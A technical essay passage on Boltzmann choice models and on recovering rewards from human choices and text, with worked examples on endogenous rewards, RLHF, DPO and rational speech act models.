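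Matějka and McKay reach a similar formula from a different starting point. Their chooser does not know the payoffs and must decide what to find out before acting. Information has a price, and the amount she buys is the expected fall in her uncertainty, measured by entropy. She never pays to distinguish situations in which she would do the same thing, so she buys only as much information as her choice reveals about the payoffs. That amount is the average of KL(p ‖ q) over the possible payoffs, where q(y) is now the overall probability that she picks y. No other q would make the average smaller, so maximising over p and q together gives the right answer. For any given q, each set of payoffs presents the problem solved above, with 1/λ as the price of information. (Matějka and McKay use λ for the price itself.)

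In their model, the default depends on the chooser's prior beliefs and on how much effort it takes to get information. If the options look alike to her beforehand, the default can be uniform, which gives the ordinary Boltzmann model. If she knows beforehand that two options are duplicates, she treats them as one, so adding a copy of reply A doesn't make her less likely to choose reply B. This answers Debreu's objection, but only for duplicates she can recognise without effort. Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because it may give her a reason to learn something relevant to both. No random utility model allows this, so observing it in an experiment would be evidence that choices vary because information takes effort to get, rather than because evaluation is noisy.

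When the default is not uniform, the same behaviour implies a different reward. Rearranging the formula gives

r(y) = (1/λ) log(p(y)/q(y)) + constant.

A researcher who assumes a uniform default mistakenly adds (1/λ) log q(y) to the reward. Suppose a customer-service worker opens 60% of her emails with thanks, 30% with an apology and 10% with a question. If she were writing on autopilot, the shares would be 75%, 15% and 10%. In the table, λ = 1 and the question has a reward of zero.

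| Opening | Share of emails | Reward with uniform default | Her actual default | Reward with actual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| Apology | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Question | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Thanks rank first with a uniform default but last with her actual default, because she uses them less often than habit alone would predict. The emails do not determine which analysis is right, and neither do tests of Luce's axiom when q is the same on every menu. Pitis observes that the formula then satisfies the axiom, with q(y) exp(λ r(y)) as the strength of each option.

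An experimenter can get around the problem by changing how much effort people make. Suppose the same people choose once in a hurry and once with plenty of time, with rationality λ₁ and λ₂. If q and r are the same both times, dividing the careful probabilities by the hurried ones cancels q:

log(p₂(y)/p₁(y)) = (λ₂ − λ₁) r(y) + constant.

This recovers r up to scale without estimating the default. But it assumes that r stays the same, which could be false if people who are short of time also want shorter or simpler replies.

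The form of the cost matters too. Ortega and Braun relate satisficing to a person who draws a limited number of candidates and keeps the best. In their example, each draw costs 0.02 and the best number of draws is 35. This is a believable model of someone who thinks of several phrasings before writing one down, but it does not give exponential weights in r. Suppose the writer draws M candidates from q, and let F(y) be the chance that a fresh draw is worse than y. Ignoring ties, she writes y with probability M q(y) F(y)^(M−1). This is proportional to q(y) exp((M − 1) log F(y)), so a researcher who knows q and fits the costly-information formula recovers log F(y) as the reward, with M − 1 as λ. A reply that beats 99% of her candidates gets a reward of about −0.01 and one that beats 99.9% gets about −0.001, even if she thinks the second is far better. The fitted reward preserves her ranking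 but loses most of the differences in how much she values the best replies.

### Probability matching

The fourth account begins with people's habit of predicting an outcome about as often as it occurs, which psychologists have studied for decades. In a typical experiment, one of two lights comes on in each trial, the left one 70% of the time, and people have to predict which it will be. Many of them choose the left light on about 70% of trials. Matching in this way succeeds only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always choosing the left light would succeed 70% of the time.

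Roger Shepard used a similar rule in 1957 to model how people confuse stimuli. The probability that a person gives an answer is proportional to the similarity between that answer's stimulus and the one shown, and similarity falls exponentially with psychological distance. This is a Boltzmann model in which the reward is minus the distance. Luce's theory allows any positive strengths in place of similarities. If the strengths form an internal distribution p*, then r(y) = log p*(y) and λ = 1.

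In 2007 Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths used this rule to turn people into steps of a sampling algorithm. At each step a computer proposes a change to a picture, for example a stick-figure animal, and a person chooses whether the old or the new version is the better example of a category such as "giraffe". The chosen version goes into the next comparison. If people match, they move from y to y′ with probability p*(y′)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)). Suppose the computer is as likely to propose y′ from y as the reverse. The rate of moves from y to y′ is then proportional to

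p*(y) p*(y′) / (p*(y) + p*(y′)).

Swapping y and y′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance when the pictures follow p*. If the proposals can eventually reach every picture, then after enough steps the sequence is a sample from the person's internal distribution. If people choose the more probable picture more often than matching predicts, so that their odds of choosing a over b are (p*(a)/p*(b))^λ with λ above 1, the sequence settles on a sharper distribution proportional to p*^λ. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the pictures follow p* or this sharper distribution.

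A reward inferred from matching may measure belief instead of value. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 70% chance that reply A is correct and a 30% chance that B is. If she matches her choices to these probabilities, she picks A 70% of the time, and the Boltzmann model assigns A a reward that is log(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. She wants the correct answer, and this difference reflects how confident she is that A is correct, not how much more she values A. Someone with the same beliefs who maximised her chance of being right would pick A every time.

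A person might also match by picking each option with the probability that it is the best one on the menu, which computer scientists call Thompson sampling. This kind of matching does not fit the formula, as an example from Pitis shows. Option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, b is independently worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and c is always worth 3. With only a and b on the menu, a is best in three of the four equally likely cases, so the odds of picking a over b are 3 to 1. With c added, a is best in two cases and b in one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1, which violates Luce's axiom. To justify the model by matching, a researcher has to assume that the person draws on strengths that stay fixed when the menu changes.

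### Which premises annotators and writers can confirm

| Reason | What r measures | Check for annotators | Check for writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Average evaluation, relative to the size of the errors | Repeat pairs and offer menus of three | None that is practical, since the menu is every string |
| Maximum entropy | Whatever reproduces the chosen averages | Predict averages left out of the fit | The same, on existing text |
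| Costly information | Value beyond what the default explains | Swap the order of replies and vary the time allowed | Collect hurried and careful replies to one prompt |
| Probability matching | Log of an internal probability | Ask for beliefs separately and pay for accuracy | None, unless something besides the writing reveals p* |

Annotators are easier to test because an experimenter controls the menu. The experimenter can show an annotator the same pair twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten it, to separate her own inconsistency from disagreement between people. If annotators nearly always repeat their choices but differ from one another, the population version of random utility is appropriate. Menus of three can distinguish Gumbel errors from mirrored ones. In the earlier example, the worst reply gets 9% of choices under Gumbel errors and 5% under mirrored ones, and a few hundred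 choices would reveal this gap if the rewards were already known from pairs.

Swapping the order of two replies measures one part of the default. If an annotator favours whichever reply comes first, that habit multiplies reply A's odds when A is first and divides them by the same amount when A is second. Taking the square root of the product of the two odds removes the habit. Swapping does not remove a default that depends on content, such as a habit of picking the longer reply, because the same reply is longer in either position. Varying the time limit can help with such defaults, if the annotators' rewards stay the same. Paying for accuracy helps test for probability matching, since an annotator who has been matching her beliefs should start to pick the answer she thinks is more likely more often, while her stated beliefs stay the same.

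Writers reveal much less, because they rarely answer the same question twice, and asking them to do so gives usable frequencies only when the plausible answers are few and short. Costly information is the most believable of the psychological accounts for writing, because writers clearly have habits of phrasing, but it requires an estimate of the default, q. Text from other writers may reflect their preferences as well as their habits, so estimating q from it could remove part of the reward the researcher hopes to find.

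A researcher working with an existing corpus can usually check only one of the four reasons, maximum entropy. She can fit the model to some features of the text and see whether it predicts others. Success would show that the features summarise the writing well, but not that r is the writers' preference. If her proof requires that, she has to assume it separately.

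## Recovering a reward from human writing

A language model trained on human text estimates how likely people are to write each reply. The logarithm of that estimate is a Boltzmann reward for any corpus, by the fixed-menu result. Some researchers claim that this reward is also useful and could replace a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Judging that claim first requires connecting the model's probabilities for single tokens to the reward of a whole reply.

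### Writing as a series of token decisions

Suppose a writer chooses one token at a time. Before each choice, she has a prefix s, which consists of the prompt x and the tokens she has written so far. Choosing token a extends the prefix to sa, and choosing a special end token finishes the reply y. Each token earns a reward r(s,a), and the reply's total reward R(x,y) is the sum. This loses no generality, since a score for the whole reply can be assigned to the last token. To keep the formulas short, let λ = 1.

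If whole replies are to follow the Boltzmann formula, the writer has to take account of what each token leads to. Let V(s) be the logarithm of a sum with one term for each way of finishing the reply from s, where each term is the exponential of the reward still to come. Then

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp q(s,a).

This is the soft Bellman equation. The score q(s,a) adds the token's own reward to the value of the prefix it creates. When a is the end token, nothing follows, so q(s,a) = r(s,a). The ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning has the maximum of q where this one has the log of summed exponentials, which is a smoothed maximum. The writer picks token a with probability

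π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a) − V(s)).

Multiplying these probabilities over the whole reply gives exp(R(x,y) − V(x)), because the V added at each token cancels the V subtracted at the next. V(x) equals log Z(x), so this is the Boltzmann model of whole replies.

The equation can also be used to recover rewards from scores. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, 2025) proved that token rewards and scores q correspond one to one if replies have a maximum length. A language model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities, can serve as q. The reward of a token is then r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(sa).

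Extracting a reward from a language model takes far less computation than deriving the language model that corresponds to a given reward. For replies of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, getting the rewards from the logits takes about a million scores. Getting the logits from the rewards means summing over about 10^94 strings, so nobody can compute them exactly.

Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction can in principle plan ahead, because the best next-token probabilities already contain V. But a real network has to learn V from the prefix alone, and small errors add up. They show that the KL divergence between the Boltzmann distribution and the network's is at most 2T times the largest error in any score, where T is the maximum length. At 500 tokens, an error of 0.001 allows a divergence of up to 1. The predicted match held in their experiments, which used tiny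 synthetic language models for which they could compute Z(x) exactly.

### A two-token example

Suppose people answer "How was the film?" with exactly two tokens, "very" or "not" followed by "good" or "bad". The second column of the table gives the reward for each answer, which is assigned entirely to the second token.

| Reply | Reward | Probability of reply | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | Log-probability of reply |
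|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 2 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.88 | −0.63 |
| very bad | 0 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.12 | −2.63 |
| not good | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | −1.63 |
| not bad | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | −1.63 |

After "very", the two possible rewards are 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so V is log 8.39, or 2.13. After "not", both rewards are 1. Their exponentials are both 2.72, so V is log 5.44, or 1.69. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but "very" is more likely to be the first word because the exponential gives extra weight to its best continuation.

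A researcher who has only the model's probabilities can use the tokens' log-probabilities as the scores q. Every V is then log 1, which is zero, so each token's reward is its own log-probability. Adding up these rewards over each reply gives the last column. Every entry is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 2.63, so she has recovered all the differences in reward between replies.

She has not recovered the rewards of the separate words. The original rewards were 0 for "very" and 2 for "good" after it, while hers are −0.50 and −0.13. The probabilities give no reason to prefer one set to the other.

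### Why token rewards are ambiguous

The same ambiguity arises with any set of logits. Adding a constant c(s) to all the logits at prefix s doesn't change the probabilities, even if the constant differs between prefixes. The next-token training loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on the probabilities. But the reward of token a after s changes by c(s) − c(sa), or by c(s) if a is the end token. In the film example, adding 5 to both logits that follow "very" lowers the reward of "very" by 5 and raises the reward of whichever word comes next by 5.

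Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it never affects which policy is best. The constants cancel over a whole reply, except for c(x), which depends only on the prompt. So a researcher can compare two replies to the same prompt, but she needs a further convention to say which word the writer valued.

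### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call a reward extracted in this way endogenous, because it comes from inside the language model. They begin with a method of offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations. The method looks for the scores q that maximise the sum, over every token in the data, of

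q(s,a) − log Σ_a′ exp q(s,a′).

This expression is just log π(a|s), so the method maximises the same quantity as next-token prediction, and the logits of a trained model solve it. Adding up the token rewards gives

r̂(x,y) = log π̂(y|x) + V(x),

where π̂ is the trained language model. (For other values of λ, divide the logarithm by λ.) This is the log-probability reward from the fixed-menu result, with V(x) as the arbitrary constant. So far, the argument applies equally to good advice, spam and the output of a die.

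To prove the substantive theorems, Li and colleagues assume that the writers' policy is optimal for one true reward r* plus an entropy bonus. For text, this means that the writers are all Boltzmann with the same r*. Let H be the length of a reply and ε the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token after any prefix.

The first theorem bounds the error in predicting which of two replies a person prefers. The model's log-probability for each reply is off by at most Hε, so the difference between two replies is off by at most 2Hε. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the predicted probability of preferring one reply is off by at most Hε/2. Since a probability can't be off by more than 1, the bound is informative for a 500-token reply only when ε is under 0.004. The theorem also assumes that people use the same r* to compare replies as to write them.

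The second theorem compares two ways of using the model. If the model imitates the writers, its expected true reward may fall short of theirs by an amount of order H²ε, because it can make a mistake at any of H tokens and each mistake can reduce the reward of up to H later ones. If developers instead train a policy to maximise r̂, the shortfall is at most of order Hε. This is because replacing r* with r̂ changes the expected reward of any policy by at most Hε, apart from the prompt term, and the trained policy does at least as well as the writers under r̂. Applying this bound once to the trained policy and once to the writers gives a shortfall of at most 2Hε.

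These are upper limits on the shortfall from imitation, so the actual shortfall may be smaller. The improved policy maximises r̂ by always giving the most probable reply. In the film example, the writers earn 1.46 on average, and a policy that always answers "very good" earns 2. That is an improvement if the other answers were slips, which is how a Boltzmann model with one reward treats them. But if some of the writers disliked the film, the policy discards their opinion.

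### How well the endogenous reward performs

Li and colleagues extracted the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two replies. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two models trained specifically as reward models and a "generative verifier", which prompts the same chatbot to judge whether a reply is good. The average is over easy, normal and hard pairs.

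| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any reward training, which is impressive, but it ranks that high because of its results on chat. It scores below Skywork on maths, code and safety, and its accuracy on the hard pairs is about chance.

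The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt, so a model does not have a single reward. On a dataset with separate preferences for four fields, a prompt describing academic readers gave 77% accuracy on academic pairs and 53% on entertainment pairs. An entertainment prompt gave 30% on academic pairs and 72% on entertainment pairs.

In a final experiment, they used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4). In the printed example, the original model switches to Python code that fails, while the trained one solves the problem directly. If a model's most probable answer is usually right, training it towards such answers could produce these gains just by making it more consistent.

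These results are weaker evidence about human writing than they first appear, for two reasons. Qwen's developers had already trained the chatbot on preferences, so its probabilities reflect more than what people write. The scores in the experiments also differ from the r̂ of the theorems, because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, the weight fell by 7% per token until it reached a floor of 0.03 at the fiftieth token. In the mathematics training, it fell by 5% per token with no floor, so the hundredth token counted for 0.6% as much as the first. With unequal weights, the constants c(s) no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on quantities that next-token training leaves arbitrary.

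### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

The case for a meaningful reward should be stronger for supervised fine-tuning, because its examples are chosen. Besides the equivalence between fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning, *Beyond Imitation*, by Li and colleagues, includes a theorem that the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, while the equivalence assumes no such penalty, so anyone citing both in a proof needs to check that they apply to the same model.

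The experiments fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples, then trained them further on one of two rewards. The first was the raw log-probability. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting models to the merely fine-tuned ones in only 40% to 51% of cases. One cause is that every extra token lowers the log-probability, so this reward favours short replies. The second reward subtracted the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

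r̂(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

With this reward, the trained models won 55% to 67% of the time. The subtraction can be interpreted in terms of costly information, with the half-trained model as the default distribution q and the reward as what remains after removing it. The implicit reward in DPO, a method of training on comparisons, has the same log-ratio form. The subtraction also avoids the arbitrary constants because it uses probabilities instead of raw logits. Weight reductions from zero to 7% per token were tested, and equal weights on all tokens worked best, which is some evidence against the position weights in *Generalist Reward Models*.

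The researchers altered a correct solution about overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. In this one example, the log-ratio showed where the error was, which a score for the whole reply would not. The demonstrations came from Open-Orca, a dataset with many replies written by language models, so any reward the method found did not come only from human writing.

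Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the extracted rewards more directly. Their training objective is next-token prediction plus a penalty on the square of each token's reward. Among rewards that differ only by shaping, the penalty favours small ones, so the constants c(s) are no longer free. They also added the model's own replies to the training data, which gave the method poor examples to contrast with the demonstrations. Then they checked whether replies with higher total reward scored better on the task.

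| Task | Measure of quality | Rank correlation, next-token prediction only | Rank correlation, with penalty and model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | ROUGE-1 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Translation | BLEU | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| School mathematics | Correct answer | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The near-zero correlations may partly reflect how they were computed, rather than the absence of a useful reward in ordinary language models. They pool replies to different prompts, and without the penalty each total includes a term that depends on the prompt and that training leaves arbitrary. Comparing replies to the same prompt would have been a fairer test.

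ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap with a text that a person wrote, so the high correlations in the first two rows show only that the reward rises with resemblance to the demonstrations. The mathematics row is the only one that uses a standard independent of wording, and its correlation is weak. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because only the final number in each solution affects the score.

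### From probable to valued

Even a perfect estimate of what people write would not make probability a reliable measure of value. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Writers give the first 60% of the time, spread evenly over 60 wordings, and the second 40% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the first answer then has probability 0.01, so the log-probability reward scores every wording of the more common answer log 40, or about 3.7, below the second answer. Researchers in language processing call this surface form competition.

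Training on the reward makes the problem worse. With the language model as the reference model, the best policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to π̂^(1 + 1/β). At β = 1, this squares every probability before normalization. The first answer's share drops from 60% to 4%, because its sixty wordings at 0.0001 each total 0.006, against 0.16 for its rival. A smaller β lowers that share further.

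Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings before taking the logarithm would put the first answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But this requires grouping texts by meaning, as the nested logit does.

A separate problem arises when a corpus mixes writers who have different rewards. Suppose half the writers give three replies rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2. Each group follows the Boltzmann formula exactly at λ = 1. Their pooled text contains the replies in proportions of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, so a single Boltzmann model fitted to it gives the middle reply a reward 0.43 lower than the other two. Yet the writers' average reward is 1 for all three replies, and nobody ranks the middle one last. The error comes from assuming that all the writers share one reward, not from any writer being less rational than the theory requires.

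Writers also have different aims. Someone parodying a bad answer, a student making an honest mistake and a company padding a web page all add probability to text that few readers would want. If a website reproduces a passage a thousand times, the passage's implicit reward is log 1000, or about 6.9, higher than that of an equally good passage that appears once. Wulfmeier and colleagues accept that pretraining data are less representative of preferred behaviour than fine-tuning data.

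One way around the wordings problem is to add "Is the answer correct?" after a question and answer, and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their formula in which the reply is one token long. It puts all wordings of an answer on equal terms, but it makes the reward a prediction of whether a writer would call the answer correct. On RM-Bench, the generative verifier, which works this way, did worse on average than the full endogenous reward.

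Subtracting a baseline can also help. Suppose an earlier checkpoint gave the first answer 30% of the time, spread over the same 60 wordings, and the second answer 70% of the time. The probability of each wording of the first answer has risen from 0.005 to 0.01, for a reward of log 2, or 0.69. The probability of the second answer has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4, for a reward of −0.56. Every wording of the first answer now has a higher reward than the second answer, because the number of wordings cancels. This works whenever both models divide each answer's probability among its wordings in the same proportions. The reward measures what changed between the checkpoints, so it is informative only if the training text used between them was better than the text used before.

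A researcher can deal with mixed authors by describing the writer or the reader in the prompt, as in the four-field experiment, or by using only text that people wrote as good examples. Either step makes a single shared reward more plausible, but the reward then depends on a judgement about which writers count as well as on the corpus.

The benchmark results, the defenders' best evidence, indicate that a log-probability reward agrees with people's preferences often enough to be useful, at least for a chatbot that already has preference training. Li and colleagues warn that training on this reward could amplify a model's biases by reinforcing false or harmful replies that fit the patterns it has learned. They suggest adding occasional feedback from people or from rule-based checks. A proof can't rely on agreement on average, so it has to include among its assumptions that probability tracks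 value.

### Rational speech acts: writing down the reward first

Linguists and psychologists have a different way to use the Boltzmann formula on language. In rational speech act models, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, the researcher states the speaker's reward before looking at what speakers say. The basic reward is informativeness. If the speaker wants to convey m, the reward of an utterance u is the log-probability that a literal-minded listener would arrive at m on hearing it, minus any cost of saying it:

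p(u|m) ∝ exp(λ(log L(m|u) − cost(u))).

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker must pick out one object with a single word. All the words take equal effort to say. A literal listener who hears "circle" will choose the blue circle, while one who hears "blue" is equally likely to choose either blue object. With λ = 1, a speaker who means the blue circle should therefore say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so she should use each half the time whatever λ is.

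Data can refute these predictions. If speakers say "circle" 80% of the time, then λ = 2, and that value must also predict their words for other sets of objects. If they nearly always call the blue square "square", informativeness alone can't be the reward. Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which word a speaker would use and which object a speaker meant, and the bets closely matched the model's predictions.

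Politeness is a harder test of the method because a polite speaker wants several things at once. In 2020 Erica Yoon, Michael Henry Tessler, Goodman and Frank studied what people say about a friend's poor performance, such as a bad poem. Their reward was a weighted sum of three parts: telling the truth, making the listener feel good, and being seen to care about both. They measured the literal meanings of the available phrases in a separate experiment, so they could not adjust the meanings to fit the choices. People who were trying to be both honest and kind about bad work tended to choose phrases such as "it wasn't terrible". The reward with all three parts explained the choices better than versions that left one out.

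Sonia Murthy and colleagues applied this model of politeness to language models in 2025. They estimated the weights for commercial models at different levels of reasoning effort, and for open models at successive points in preference training. The reasoning models put more weight on being informative than on being kind, and prompting for one goal or the other shifted the weights in the expected direction. In the open models, the largest shifts came early in training. The base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback data or training method.

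These estimates are easier to interpret than a log-probability because each weight belongs to a goal the researchers defined in advance. But they cover only the goals the researchers chose and a short list of phrases the experimenter supplied. The experimenter also knows what the speaker is trying to convey, such as which object she means or how bad the poem was. A corpus rarely records this, so anyone applying the same test to ordinary writing would first have to guess what each writer knew and wanted to say.

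## Deriving the RLHF policy from the assumption

When researchers ask people to choose between replies, they know which options people had, which is a large advantage over working from text. RLHF uses these choices to train a chatbot, and the derivation of the chatbot's policy contains two exponentials. One comes from the Boltzmann model of the annotator, and the other comes from the KL penalty and would be there however people chose. A proof about RLHF may need either exponential or both.

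### Fitting a score to the votes

Suppose a share P of annotators pick reply a over reply b. Developers fit a score s(x,y) by maximum likelihood. With many votes, this means choosing the difference d = s(x,a) − s(x,b) that maximises

P log σ(d) + (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative is P − σ(d), so the best d satisfies σ(d) = P. This much is true whatever the annotators are doing. The Boltzmann assumption enters when we replace P with σ(λ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))). Because σ is strictly increasing, d must then equal λ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)). If a chain of comparisons connects all the replies to a prompt, these differences add up along the chain and give

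s(x,y) = λ r(x,y) + c(x).

This step uses the assumption twice. The logistic curve converts a share of votes into a gap in reward, and because each reply has a single reward, gaps from different pairs can be added.

As with a single menu, votes can't determine c(x) or separate λ from the scale of r, however many we collect. If λ differs between prompts, the fitted score is λ(x) r(x,y) + c(x). Suppose people care equally about getting a good poem and a good tax answer but judge poems less consistently. The fitted gaps will be smaller for poems, and we can't tell from the votes whether people judge poems less consistently or care less about them.

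### Maximising the score under the KL penalty

Developers next look for the policy π that maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. Let

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) now makes these probabilities add up to one. The algebra is the same as for costly information, with β as the price of moving away from the default:

E_π[s(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

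Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. This argument requires no assumption about people, so it would also hold if s were the length of the reply or a score from a program that checks code.

Substituting s = λr + c(x) gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((λ/β) r(x,y)).

The constant c(x) is absorbed into Z(x), and λ and β appear only as a ratio. The table shows the result for the three replies with rewards 2, 1 and 0, using a reference model that gives the highest probability to the reply with reward 0.

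| Reply | Reward | Share of choices at λ = 1 | Reference model | Policy at λ/β = 1 | Policy at λ/β = 2 | Policy at λ/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.9999 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.00007 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.000000005 |

Doubling the annotators' consistency has the same effect as halving β. If a company replaces hurried annotators with careful ones with the same tastes and keeps β fixed, its chatbot will give the top reply more often. A value of β that worked well on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

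### DPO

In practice the two stages are expensive, because developers have to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for π* for the score:

s(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. But the two replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a loss that depends only on the language model:

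−log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ).

Developers train the language model to minimise this loss on the recorded votes. Papers usually call β log(π/π_ref) the model's implicit reward, but calling it the "log-ratio reward" avoids confusion with the annotators' r. In the example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy's probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 give log-ratio rewards of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Successive rewards differ by exactly 1, as expected.

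Rafailov and colleagues proved that any score can be written this way, because there is always a policy whose log-ratio reward equals the score up to a constant for each prompt. They also found that the gradient of the loss gives most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

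The derivation treats a reply as one choice, but the language model writes it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, connect the two using the soft Bellman equation, with the reference model added. If V(s) is the value of a prefix s under the penalised objective, each token a contributes

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(sa) − V(s).

A token's log-ratio is its own reward plus the change it makes in V. Over a whole reply, the V terms cancel except for V(x), which is the same for both replies in a comparison and so drops out of the loss, as Z did.

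In the film example, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each word a probability of one half, the log-ratios are 0.19 for "very" and 0.57 for "good" after it, whereas the original rewards were 0 and 2. The total log-ratio for "very good" still exceeds the total for "very bad" by exactly 2, but the split between the two words is as ambiguous as it was for rewards recovered from text.

### Which results need people to be Boltzmann

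| Result | What it requires | Must people follow the Boltzmann model? |
|---|---|---|
| π* ∝ π_ref exp(s/β) | Any score for which Z is finite | No |
| Z cancels in DPO | A loss that uses only differences in score | No |
| DPO and RLHF reach the same policy | The same loss and votes, and models that can represent any score or policy | No |
| That policy is the best one for the annotators' own r | Exact fitting, and a suitable β | Yes |
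| s = λr + c(x) | Comparisons that connect the replies | Yes |
| Estimates of r improve steadily with more votes | Enough votes on the relevant replies | Yes |

The third row may be surprising, since accounts of DPO usually list the Bradley-Terry model among its premises. DPO and RLHF need the formula as a fitting rule. Even if people do not follow it, both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of scores and reach the same best fit. If both methods used Thurstone's normal curve instead of σ, Z would still cancel and the best policy would still be exponential in the score. Proving that DPO equals RLHF therefore does not require a theory of human choice, although proving that either method gives people what they want does.

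The assumption is also needed to calculate how many votes are enough. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies whose true gap is 1 at λ = 1. The estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 1.44. Optimising the policy divides the estimated gap by β, so a weak KL penalty amplifies errors in the fitted reward along with the reward itself. At β = 0.1, the policy's log-odds between the two replies could be from 5.6 to 14.4 if the reference model is indifferent.

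Some recent guarantees do not rely on a model of human choices. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true reward of every reply is available. It proves that the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts, not votes. With T steps of gradient ascent, the shortfall has an extra term of order T^(−1/4). The paper also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights are bounded, and that the features seen in training come to cover the whole feature space as prompts are added.

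For the realistic case in which prompts do not yet cover that space, the paper also assumes that the features of the possible replies to a prompt are linearly independent. This can hold only if a prompt has no more possible replies than there are features, which excludes free text. The theorem concerns the optimisation of a given reward r. Applying it to human feedback requires a separate bound on the error in r, and deriving that bound again requires a model of human choice.

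### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior over replies, exp(s/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. By the identity above, maximising the penalised score is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which statisticians call variational inference.

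They offer this as an explanation of why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring reply, even when the scoring is perfect. They also point to a related method that minimises a different divergence from the same kind of target. That method is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but performs comparably. In their view, RLHF works because it approximates a good target distribution. On this reading, it can fail in two separate ways, by choosing the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly.

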